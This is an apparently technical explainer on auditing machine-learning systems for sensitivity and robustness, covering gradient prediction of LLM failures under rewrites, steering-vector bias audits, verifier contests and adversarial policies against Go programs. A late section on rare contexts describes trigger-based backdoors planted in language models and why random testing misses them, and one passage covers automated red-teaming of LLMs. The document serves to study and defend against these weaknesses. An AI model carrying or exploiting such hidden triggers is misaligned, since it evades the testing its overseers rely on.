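In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a gradient could predict which rewrites of a question would make a model answer wrongly. They used two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, and 500 multiple-choice questions, each with six rewrites that made changes such as adding irrelevant information or rearranging the grammar. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly in the original wording and counted a failure whenever a rewrite led to a wrong answer.

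They first tried to predict failures from the gradient. For each wrong option j, let m_j be the logit of the correct option minus the logit of j, and let g_j be the gradient of m_j with respect to a hidden state halfway through the model. If a rewrite moves that hidden state by δ, the estimated new margin is m_j + g_jᵀδ. They predicted that the model would fail if this estimate fell below zero for at least one j.

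The estimate did badly on Qwen. It almost never predicted that the margin would fall below zero, although 193 rewrites failed. When used to rank rewrites by risk, it had an AUROC of 0.683. AUROC is the probability that a failing rewrite gets a higher risk score than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The margin on the original question, which does not depend on the rewrite, had an AUROC of 0.869.

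A better score combined the original margin, how far the rewrite had moved the hidden state by a certain layer (the displacement), and how much that displacement grew over the next few layers (the gain).

| Model | Rewrites | Failures | AUROC, margin alone | AUROC, margin, displacement and gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2,394 | 193 | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2,568 | 185 | 0.787 | 0.910 |

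Hu and colleagues left out one kind of rewrite and some of the questions when fitting the score, so each test used new material. But they chose the layers using the same data, which probably inflates the results somewhat. On ReClor, a separate set of reasoning questions, the score reached 0.926 for Qwen, while the margin alone reached 0.956. The score also predicted that 10% of rewrites would fail, but only 2.5% did. A version that replaced the gain with the displacement at the later layer reached 0.978, but Hu and colleagues devised it after seeing the first result.

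Some of the failures may also be reasonable answers to a changed question. An AI system screened a sample of the original rewrites and rejected every example from three of the six kinds because those rewrites might have changed the task. The score worked about equally well on the examples that passed.

Despite these limits, the score can help an auditor choose which rewrites to test. Hu and colleagues used it to search for risky rewrites of 241 new questions without looking at the model's answers. Of the rewrites selected as risky, 20% failed, compared with 2.5% of those rated low-risk. The method requires white-box access to the model, as well as each question's correct answer and original wording.

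Gradients may still be useful for text, even though the first estimate failed. That estimate followed the hidden state at one position, from the middle of the model, but a rewrite changes many positions. In a later experiment on ReClor, Hu and colleagues worked near the end of the model and replaced only the hidden state at the last position with the one from the rewritten prompt. The gradient's estimate of how this replacement changed the margin was off by 0.18 on average, while the replacement's actual effect differed from that of the full rewrite by 0.39. Leaving out the changes to the rest of the prompt therefore caused more error than treating the model as linear.

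### Why there is no single dangerous direction

The rewrite study gives several reasons to doubt that any single direction in a language model's hidden states would make it fail on most questions, even though one fixed pattern can fool an image classifier on most photographs.

Hu and colleagues showed that direction matters, using 44 questions for which Qwen had failed on one rewrite but not on another. They split the displacement at a late layer into a part that continued the earlier displacement and a sideways part. Then they replaced the failing rewrite's sideways direction with that of the harmless one, keeping all the sizes the same. This corrected 75% of the failures, compared with about 39% for random sideways directions. The reverse swap made 34% of the harmless rewrites fail, compared with about 1% for random directions.

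The harmful direction depends on the question and even on its layout. Hu and colleagues presented ReClor questions with the answer options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that made Qwen fail in at least one order, 28 did so in only one order, three in two, one in three, and none in all four.

An example near the output shows how the layout can matter. Suppose the correct answer is option A and its closest rival is option C. The gradient of the margin is then roughly the unembedding row for "A" minus the row for "C". If every option moves down one place, the same two answers become B and D, and the gradient becomes roughly the row for "B" minus the row for "D". A shift that lowers the margin in the first layout may leave it unchanged or raise it in the second.

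This pattern isn't conclusive, because the margin also varies with the order. A rewrite might push the same way every time but cause a failure only where the margin is small. Applying one question's correction to another is a more direct test. For each failure, Hu and colleagues computed the difference between one component's output on the original question and on the rewrite, and added it back. This corrected 16 of 37 failures. Corrections of the same size from other questions with the same correct letter worked in only 10 of 148 attempts, and random ones never worked. If one shared direction caused the failures, corrections from other questions should have worked nearly as well as the question's own.

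In Gemma, corrections for different questions pointed in partly similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.34 across kinds of rewrite and 0.47 within a kind, where 1 means the same direction. Unrelated directions in a space of that size would typically score about 0.01 above or below zero. An auditor might therefore use an average direction to decide where to start looking, but should recompute the direction for each prompt and test multiple-choice decisions in every option order.

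### Moving a concept inside the model

An auditor often wants to know whether a particular concept, such as an applicant's gender, affects a credit decision. Changing the word "female" to "male" tests only the most obvious way text conveys gender. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) instead change the model's internal representation of the concept.

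A steering vector is a direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to a concept. To find one for gender, Cyberey and colleagues run the model on sentences that range from stereotypically masculine to stereotypically feminine. They average the hidden states for each end of the scale, weighting each state by how strongly the model associates its sentence with that end, and then subtract one average from the other. The sentences don't have to come from the same field as the decision.

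The audit then removes explicit mentions of gender from each test prompt and replaces its hidden state h at one layer with

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv.

Here v is the steering vector and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. The number ρ measures how much of the concept the prompt already contains, so subtracting ρv̂ moves the hidden state to a neutral point. The auditor varies λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2, runs the remaining layers for each value, and fits a straight line to the outputs. The slope is the model's sensitivity to the concept. For small λ, it equals the dot product of the output's gradient with v, so the method computes a directional derivative along a direction whose meaning people can recognise.

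The auditor compares the average slope with a threshold. A credit model should have a slope near zero for gender, whereas an admissions model should respond clearly to qualifications. Cyberey and colleagues tested only requirements of the first kind, in four simulated tasks:

- deciding whether to convict a defendant, and whether to impose the death penalty, from a single quoted remark in African American or mainstream English
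- rating 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks
- admitting students to university on the basis of grades, activities, recommendation letters and a first name
- answering medical exam questions about patients of different genders and ethnicities

They compared steering with black-box tests that changed the prompt, using open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the admissions and medical tasks, both methods found differences of less than one percentage point for most models, which suggests that steering doesn't always indicate bias. In the other two tasks, the methods often gave conflicting results.

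The credit task gives the best evidence that steering can find a real problem. In the table, a negative score means the model rated women as bad risks less often than it did men.

| Model | Gender stated in prompt | Strongly gendered first names | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
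| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

Stating an applicant's gender barely affected Llama's ratings, but steering suggested a difference of about five points. Cyberey and colleagues then replaced the stated gender with first names that US parents give almost exclusively to girls or to boys. The gap grew to 4.26 points, close to the steering result. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, using names reversed the direction of the original black-box finding, bringing it into agreement with steering. An auditor who tested only the word "female" would have missed a bias that ordinary applications could trigger.

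The judicial task is harder to interpret. Here a positive score means more convictions for Black defendants.

| Model | Dialect of the remark | Race stated in prompt | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B (legal) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

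Cyberey and colleagues take the disagreement between the two black-box columns as a sign that such tests are unreliable, and note that the two steering vectors always agree on the direction. But the black-box results show how the models respond to those prompts. All four models convicted Black defendants less often when the prompt stated their race. A model may react differently to an open mention of race than to a subtler signal, in which case both findings are correct for different inputs. Steering results can also depend heavily on the vector. Saul-7B scored 19.66 with one vector and 4.62 with the other, though the two came from different layers, which may explain some of the gap.

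Steering could also disturb other information in the hidden state. To check this in the credit task, Cyberey and colleagues measured the share of the variation in ratings explained by each of the other variables, such as credit history or savings. These shares changed by at most 0.01 under steering, compared with up to 0.07 when they added names. The gender vector therefore seems fairly separate from the financial information.

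The method assumes that a concept lies along a straight line in the hidden states, which isn't true of every concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis, finds that the effects of steering vary widely between prompts and that steering is unreliable for many behaviours. Steering works better when the example pairs used to build the vector all differ in about the same direction, which an auditor can check beforehand.

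The average slope can also hide uneven effects. If steering toward "female" raises the bad-credit rate by five points for half the applicants and lowers it by five for the rest, the average is zero and the model passes an audit that checks only the average. As with gradients, the auditor should also average the squared slopes, which can't cancel.

### Can a real input produce a steered state?

A steering audit is informative about deployment only if real text can have a similar effect on the model. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely moves a model into a hidden state that no prompt can produce exactly. This is because the possible prompts form a list, though an endless one, while hidden states vary continuously, so prompts reach only isolated points in the space of hidden states. The proof doesn't cover models that store their numbers at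 reduced precision, but experiments with one such model gave results consistent with it.

An audit only needs a real prompt whose hidden state is close enough to lead to the same decision, not an exact match, and the paper doesn't establish how close prompts can get. The experiment with first names provides some evidence that they can get close enough in the credit task. Names that US parents give more often to girls lay further toward the feminine end of the steering vector, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82, and the ratings changed in the direction predicted from steering. The judicial result has no comparable support, because stating the defendant's race moved the conviction rate in the opposite direction from steering.

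An auditor can run the same check on any concept. The auditor first measures where real prompts fall along the steering vector and limits λ to that range. Cyberey and colleagues set the range using the sentences they built and tested the vector with, and they acknowledge that these may not resemble the inputs in an actual audit. The auditor then looks for ordinary text that moves the hidden state the same way, and checks whether it changes the decision in the same way as steering. If the auditor finds no such text, the steering result still shows that the model's decision can depend on the concept, but not that any applicant or defendant would be affected.

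## Limits: high dimension, local approximation and distant failures

An auditor can run thousands of tests on a language model, or on other kinds of systems, and still miss the harmful inputs. When a system has many inputs, random changes to them almost never come close to the worst possible change. Derivatives can find the worst direction, but they describe only small changes around the inputs the auditor starts from. Some serious failures lie far from any ordinary input.

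### Random tests and worst-case tests

Let g be the gradient of an outcome with respect to d inputs, and let u be a random direction of length 1. A small step of size ε along u changes the outcome by about εgᵀu. Since a random direction spreads its weight evenly over the d dimensions on average, (gᵀu)² averages |g|²/d. A random step therefore typically changes the outcome by

ε|g|/√d,

whereas a step along g changes it by ε|g|.

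The worst step has √d times the effect of a typical random step of the same size, where d is the number of inputs. For a system that reads two thermometers, the ratio is only 1.4. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the ratio is about 388. Even among a million random steps on that photograph, the largest effect would typically be only about 1.3% of the worst step's, so a fragile system can pass a noise test with very many samples.

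Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result for the distance to a decision boundary. If the shortest change that flips a linear classifier's decision has length r, a change in a random direction must have length about r√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. Within a random m-dimensional subspace, the shortest change that flips the decision has length about r√(d/m), or about 10r when m is 1% of d. The result extends to curved boundaries that are nearly flat. When m is 1% of d, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 500r. The formula closely matched measurements on deep image classifiers of the time.

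Real noise can change a policy's output much more than a random perturbation of the same size, because errors in different inputs often occur together. Suppose the planned cost rises by $1 for each degree that any one of 1,000 thermometers reads too high. Independent errors of one degree typically change the cost by about $32, but a shared calibration error of one degree changes it by $1,000. An auditor who tests for noise should therefore use simulated errors that are correlated in the same way as real ones.

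The gap is different if the perturbation budget limits each input separately. The worst change then moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the outcome, which adds ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). Moving every input up or down by ε at random typically changes the outcome by ε|g|. The ratio between the two depends on how the sensitivity is spread over the inputs:

- If all the photograph's numbers matter equally, it is again 388.
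- If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve around zero, it is about 310.
- If only one input matters, it is 1, and random tests find the worst effect at once.

### The cost of finding the direction

The amount of computation needed to find a sensitive direction depends mainly on whether the auditor has the weights. An auditor without them can run the system once at the original input and once more after nudging each of the d inputs in turn, which takes d + 1 queries. (The two-sided nudges described earlier are more accurate but take 2d.) Each query returns every output, so the same queries give the whole Jacobian. An auditor with the weights can use automatic differentiation, which avoids this dependence on d.

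| Task | With weights | Without weights | Photograph, without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at one input | one forward and one reverse pass | d + 1 queries | 150,529 |
| Leading singular vector at one input | two products per round of power iteration | d + 1 queries | 150,529 |
| Shared direction from 200 inputs | 200 gradients | 200(d + 1) queries | 30 million |

The auditor can save queries by measuring the slope along m random perpendicular directions instead of all d. The resulting estimate is the gradient's projection onto those directions, which typically keeps a fraction √(m/d) of its length. For the photograph, a step along an estimate from 1,505 directions has a tenth of the effect of the worst step of the same size, or about 39 times the effect of a random one. Keeping half the gradient's length takes 37,632 directions. Estimates from few directions can therefore be good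 enough to find a failure by repeated steps, but not to draw an accurate sensitivity map.

If the auditor has the weights of a similar model, that model's leading directions may work better than random ones, because patterns computed on one image classifier often fooled others.

A shared direction also depends on how many inputs the auditor samples. Suppose no gradient is longer than L, and the gradient second-moment matrix has top eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂. By standard results on random matrices, keeping the error in the top direction below a small angle η (in radians) takes at most about

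L²λ₁ log d / (η²(λ₁ − λ₂)²)

gradients, up to a constant factor. The number of inputs matters little, because d enters only through its logarithm. The gap between the eigenvalues matters much more. For the same L and d, the formula requires about 3,400 times as many gradients when the eigenvalues are 5,000 and 4,900 as when they are 8,088 and 712.

### When no few directions summarise the risk

Some systems have no small set of directions worth mapping. Suppose a policy has 10,000 inputs and faces 10,000 equally common situations, and in each situation a one-unit change in a different input costs $100. The gradient second-moment matrix then has the same eigenvalue, 1, in every direction. A one-unit change along any fixed direction has a root-mean-square cost of $1 across situations, even though each situation has a direction that costs $100.

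A small top eigenvalue therefore shows that no single fixed pattern does much harm on average, but the system may still be vulnerable, because someone who can see the current input may be able to compute the worst direction for it. The auditor can detect this case by dividing the sum of all the eigenvalues, which equals the average squared length of the gradient, by the largest eigenvalue. The result is roughly the number of directions the system is sensitive to, which is 10,000 here but only 1.09 for the power system with mixed congested and uncongested hours.

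Real systems fall between these extremes. The eigenvalues of the image classifier ResNet-110 fell off slowly, and the rewrites that made a language model fail pushed it in different directions for different questions. For such systems, the auditor should report the largest gradients at individual inputs and recompute the direction for each input. Monitoring a few fixed directions would offer little protection.

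### How far a linear estimate holds

A gradient predicts that a step of size ε along u will change the outcome by εgᵀu. By Taylor's theorem, the error of this prediction is at most

½Kε²,

where K is the largest curvature along the step. Doubling the step quadruples the error. The prediction for a step along g stays accurate to within a fraction η up to a step size of 2η|g|/K.

In the earlier example, two plants share a demand of 90 MW. The lowest cost of meeting a demand of D megawatts is D²/15 dollars an hour, so at 90 MW the slope is $12 an hour per MW and the curvature is 2/15.

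| Extra demand | Linear estimate | Actual increase in cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 MW | $108 | $113.40 | $5.40 |
| 18 MW | $216 | $237.60 | $21.60 |

The estimate is therefore within 10% of the linear term up to 18 MW. An auditor who doesn't know the curvature can try a step and then half that step. If the error falls to about a quarter of its original size, curvature explains the error. This check doesn't work with very small steps because of rounding error.

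Curvature measured at a single point can also be misleading. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its curvature is zero almost everywhere, and all the error in a linear estimate comes from the kinks between pieces. The estimate is exact up to the first kink and may be badly wrong beyond it.

A verifier, a program that tries to prove properties of neural networks, can prove a bound on the approximation error, which would otherwise be a guess. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test from an annual contest for verifiers. The network controls a taxiing aircraft and has four inputs. For each of 60 linear formulas, the verifier had to determine whether the network's output stays within a given margin of the formula throughout a region of inputs. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved this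 in 59 cases and found a counterexample in the other.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a system's derivatives are small or useless even though a change within the budget would greatly alter its output. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant with input x a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−50x)), and the lender approves anyone above 50%. At x = 1, the slope is about 10⁻²⁰. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability rounds to exactly 1 and the computed gradient is zero, so the decision looks stable, but it flips if x falls by slightly more than 1. The raw score, 50x, has a slope of 50, so its gradient does show the sensitivity.

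Rounding the inputs has a similar effect. If the software in the two-region power system rounded temperatures to whole degrees, the derivative would be zero almost everywhere, but a tiny temperature change that crossed a rounding threshold would add $100 to the planned cost.

Masking can make a weak defence look strong. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, describes a cycle in which researchers countered one-step attacks with adversarial training, others developed multi-step attacks, defensive distillation was used against those, and later attacks defeated it. Defensive distillation, a well-known case of masking, made networks so confident that the gradients of their probabilities nearly vanished, but attacks that used the raw scores still worked.

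An auditor can check for masking in several ways:

- Compare the linear estimate with the actual change at several step sizes, up to the full budget.
- Enlarge the budget until it allows any input to become any other. The search should then succeed every time, and if it doesn't, it is getting stuck.
- Run a search that uses no gradients, or try harmful inputs computed on a similar model. If either one finds more failures than the gradient search, the gradients are misleading.
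- Differentiate the raw scores, or replace a rounding step with a smooth one when computing derivatives, and test the results on the real system.

The 2026 contest shows how much a gradient search can miss. One set of 60 questions included counterexamples that its designers had hidden from projected gradient descent. A simple baseline program that relied on this search found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. The makers of α,β-CROWN also designed these questions, but the runner-up, Vibecheck, was built separately and found 39.

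Gradients worked much better on networks that weren't designed to make them misleading. For two small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs each, the gradient-based baseline found all 662 violations that the best verifiers found, while a black-box search found only 203. So gradients can have a large advantage even with a few dozen inputs.

### Finding a failure and proving there is none

A single bad input is enough to show that a system can fail, and anyone can check it by running the system on that input. Proving that no such input exists means covering every point in the perturbation budget, so an unsuccessful search does not rule one out.

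A Lipschitz bound gives one of the simplest proofs that small input changes cannot alter a decision. A number L is a Lipschitz bound for f if |f(x) − f(x′)| is never more than L|x − x′|. If the decision changes only when f moves by at least m, no input change shorter than m/L can alter it. Multiplying the largest singular values of a system's parts gives a valid L, but often a loose one. In the power example, the product was 306, while the smallest valid L was 117. If an alarm sounds when the planned cost rises by $234, the true safe distance is 2 degrees, but the product guarantees only 0.76 degrees. The looseness can multiply with each layer, and finding the smallest valid L is NP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

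Asking whether a network can produce a bad output is also NP-hard. The 2026 contest included networks that encode logic puzzles, in which the solver must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Let each input between 0 and 1 stand for a variable. The clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" then becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)),

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. A second part of the network computes xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1), which is zero only if xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes every clause 1 and every one of these checks 0 is a solution to the puzzle. A method that quickly answered such questions for every network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

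This result concerns the worst case, and many individual questions are much easier. Four programs solved all 100 of the contest's logic networks, which had up to 100 variables.

Most successful verifiers combine bounds on each unit's output with splitting the problem into cases. For example, in the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the bounds shows that y is at most 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never active together. Splitting the range at x = 0 gives this exact bound, since one unit is inactive in each half. A network with n units that could each be active or inactive can require up to 2ⁿ cases, so verifiers are designed to avoid splitting on most units.

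An exact search has the same difficulty. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, found the exact worst input changes for a forecaster with 12 inputs and 70 ReLU units. They also studied missing data, where the operator replaces a lost weather reading with zero or its average. This replacement can change the input too much for a derivative to describe the effect. The worst combination of missing readings lowered the forecast more than realistic changes to the readings did. With only six weather readings, an auditor could test all 64 combinations.

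### What current verifiers can settle

Eight teams competed on 25 sets of questions in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 contest had 30 sets, 24 of them in the main track. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its makers wrote in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108.

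| System | Inputs | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for small control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Power-flow prediction with constraint checks | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
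| VGG16 photograph classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its questions allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny, but the contest's designers had removed the easy questions about them. The power-flow questions are the closest to an audit of a composed system, because the network both predicts a plan and computes how far that plan breaks the grid's limits.

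Verifiers can give wrong answers. One of them, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about the vision transformers. The scoring was unlikely to expose a false proof there, because the designers had removed the questions with known counterexamples. On other networks, the judges counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect. Even α,β-CROWN had one incorrect answer. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future contests should require proofs that others can check.

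Training a network so that its robustness can be proved can reduce its accuracy, and the proofs can still take too long. The contest's designers trained six image classifiers this way and allowed 1,000 seconds for each test image. One CIFAR-10 classifier, tested with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, was 83.5% accurate on unaltered images. The verifier certified 66.0% of images and ran out of time on 6.6%. A wider version was 85.4% accurate, but the verifier certified only 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%. If all the unfinished cases were robust, the wider classifier would be robust on more images, 74.6% compared with 72.6%. An auditor should therefore report unfinished cases separately from failures.

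Language models are much harder. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses Jacobians to bound how much GPT-2's next-word prediction changes when its embeddings change slightly. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. At a radius of 0.002, the method verified 40% of 50 samples, but that figure depends on a safety multiplier the researchers chose by testing. With a multiplier of 1.5, the method verified 54% of samples but got some wrong, and raising the multiplier to 2 removed these errors. The result is therefore a well-tested estimate, not a full proof.

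### Failures far from ordinary inputs

A certificate for one photograph covers only small changes to that photograph. For the control systems with two to six state variables, verifiers could cover every state in a bounded range, but this isn't feasible for policies with thousands of inputs. A failure may therefore lie outside every region an auditor has examined.

The board game Go provides the clearest example. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Human amateurs can easily beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by steering the program into unusual positions. Typically, KataGo's stones form a ring around some of the adversary's stones, and KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late. The attack also beat other superhuman programs, and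 human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

A sensitivity map built from ordinary games would probably have missed this. The gradient second-moment matrix averages over the positions a program visits, so a position that occurs with probability p contributes only p times its squared gradient, and one that never occurs contributes nothing. The adversary also reaches its winning position through a long series of legal moves, not through a small change to an ordinary position.

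Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the work of KataGo's developers, who had already added known attack positions to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained a version through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a program with a different type of network. They then trained new adversaries, which could query the defended program's network but not use its gradients. The table shows results for the first two defences. The third column gives the number of positions the defended program examined before each move (64 is enough for superhuman play).

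| Defence | New adversary's wins | Positions examined | Adversary's training compute, as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 | not given here |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 | under 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |

After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few percent of games to the earlier adversaries it had trained against. But most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, with differences that matter little to a human player. The program with a different network also lost to ring attacks, so the original network design wasn't the cause. Defences helped more when the program searched deeply, which suggests that they made attacks harder without removing the weakness.

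An opponent in Go chooses half of all the moves, so it can change the policy's input far more than a small sensor perturbation would. The KataGo results are therefore evidence about how easily an adversary can manipulate a policy, not about how it handles ordinary noise. They cover networks only up to May 2024, and KataGo's training has continued since then.

Retraining can also move a weakness in much simpler systems. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a neural network that corrects errors in a quantum computer. An attacking program found one input that was especially easy to exploit. Retraining the network cut successful attacks on that input by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339, but a newly trained attacker found a different weak point.

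### Rare contexts

A language model may behave well on every ordinary prompt and badly in one rare context, for example when a prompt contains a trigger that someone planted during training. Suppose the bad behaviour depends on ReLU(s − 4), where s is the number of words that match a five-word trigger. This term is zero for any prompt with four or fewer matches. An auditor who starts from an ordinary prompt sees no gradient and no effect from swapping any single word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10²⁵ possible five-word sequences.

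Ordinary testing can only put an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs. If n random prompts all produce good answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 failures a day in a system that handles a million daily prompts. This limit applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts, so it gives no protection against someone who knows the trigger.

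### Searching beyond ordinary inputs

The simplest response is to start the search from many different points. Xu and Teng recommend repeated runs because a single gradient search can stop at a change that is only locally the worst. If a fraction q of starting points leads to a failure, n independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1%, about 300 starts give a 95% chance of finding it. But q may be zero for a distant failure if the starting points are all ordinary inputs. For the five-word trigger, q is close to zero even when the starting points are random text.

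The auditor should therefore vary the kind of starting point as well as the number. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses quality-diversity search to find situations in which a game-playing agent does badly. The search keeps the most harmful example of each of many kinds, instead of only the worst overall. It needs neither gradients nor a trained adversary, so it avoids much of the computation that the Go attacks required. But the auditor must define these kinds, and may leave out the one that matters.

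Trained adversaries can find failures that nobody thought to describe, but they tend to repeat whatever works first. *GPT-Red* (2026), a study of automated attacks on language models, trains attackers and defenders against each other and reports that this made the defenders more robust to attacks held back for testing. The attackers often settled on a narrow class of methods, but training them against several defenders at once made their attacks more varied.

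For rare contexts, an auditor with white-box access could also work backwards from the model's internals, first looking for a direction in the hidden states that produces the bad behaviour, as with steering vectors, and then searching for real text that shifts the hidden states in that direction. The auditor can easily check a candidate text by running the model on it, but finding one in a capable model is still an open research problem. The search may also turn up text that would push almost any model into bad behaviour, instead of the specific context that matters.

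## Whether sensitivity maps predict what an attacker finds

A sensitivity map is useful for security only if the inputs it ranks highest are the ones an attacker would alter. To test this, an auditor first computes the map and records which inputs should matter most within a given perturbation budget. The auditor then runs a separate, derivative-free search for the most harmful changes within the same budget. Random changes of the same size provide a baseline.

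If random changes do as much harm as a thorough search, the system has no especially sensitive directions to map. If the search does far more harm, and does it through the inputs the map ranks highest, the map has correctly predicted what the search found. If the harm comes through low-ranked inputs, the map has missed some of the system's sensitivity, for instance because of gradient masking. The comparison should include as many random changes as the search makes attempts, because the most harmful of 6,000 random changes will usually do more harm than the most harmful of 50.

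### Four surrogates for a heat exchanger

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, a March 2026 study, comes close to this test. It examines four neural surrogates, which are networks that stand in for a slow physical simulation. They take about two milliseconds to predict what the simulation computes in 45 to 90 minutes. The simulated device is a heat exchanger similar to designs that engineers have studied for advanced reactors.

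Each surrogate has 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the fluid at the inlet, and the heat entering through the wall at 100 points along its length. The output is the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points, or 15,908 numbers in all. On 310 test cases, all four surrogates had average errors of 1.3% to 1.5%, so ordinary accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. Their designs differ:

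- POD-DeepONet builds each predicted field from 32 fixed patterns found in the training data.
- S-DeepONet reads the 100 heat values one after another, as a sequence.
- MIMONet and NOMAD take in all the heat values at once and combine them with the position in different ways.

The search used differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate changes, mixes them, and retains the ones that do more damage. This method needs only the surrogate's outputs. The search could replace 1, 3, 5 or 10 inputs with any values within one standard deviation of their averages. An attack succeeded if it moved the predicted fields by more than 30% of their original size.

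### Effective perturbation dimension

The map in this study consists of the lengths of the Jacobian's columns. The length sᵢ is the distance the whole output moves per unit change in input i alone. The effective perturbation dimension summarises how these lengths are spread:

d_eff = (s₁ + … + sₙ)² / (s₁² + … + sₙ²).

d_eff is 1 if only one input has any effect, and 100 if 100 inputs matter equally. For the planned cost in the two-region power system, where the two lengths are 60 and 100, it is 160²/13,600, or 1.88.

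A low value means that an attacker needs to control few inputs. To prove this, let S be the sum of the lengths, Q the sum of their squares, and m the largest length. No length exceeds m, so sᵢ² ≤ m·sᵢ for every input, and adding these up gives Q ≤ mS. Dividing both sides by S√Q gives

m/√Q ≥ √Q/S = 1/√d_eff.

If the columns are perpendicular to one another, changing every input by ε moves the output by ε√Q, to first order. Changing only the most sensitive input moves it by εm. An attacker who can change only one input can therefore achieve at least 1/√d_eff of the effect of changing them all. This minimum is 99% when d_eff is 1.02, 48% when it is 4.35, and 18% when it is 32.

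The bound can fail if the columns aren't perpendicular. Planned cost is a single number, so the effects of the two thermometers add up. Raising both readings by a degree adds $160, and raising only the more sensitive one adds $100. That is 62.5% of the full effect, which is below the bound of 1/√1.88, or 73%. A weaker guarantee of 1/d_eff always holds, because changing every input moves the output by at most εS, and m/S is at least Q/S². For the heat exchanger, the study reports that the columns were nearly perpendicular on average.

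### What the search found

The table gives the percentage of test cases in which the search succeeded, followed by the percentage for random changes to the same number of inputs.

| Surrogate | d_eff | Mean column length | One input | Three inputs | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 24.5 / 0.6 | 25.2 / 1.9 | 29.6 / 8.7 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 17.1 / 0.3 | 94.5 / 1.0 | 100 / 8.7 |
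| MIMONet | 31.93 | 0.0023 | 9.4 / 0.3 | 13.1 / 0.3 | 36.1 / 0.6 |
| NOMAD | 31.32 | 0.0022 | 8.6 / 0.0 | 22.6 / 0.0 | 62.3 / 1.6 |

The search did far better than random tries in every case, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because each case got only 50 random tries, while the search could evaluate up to 6,000 candidates for one input and more for several. With 102 inputs, 50 random picks of a single input have a 39% chance of including any particular input.

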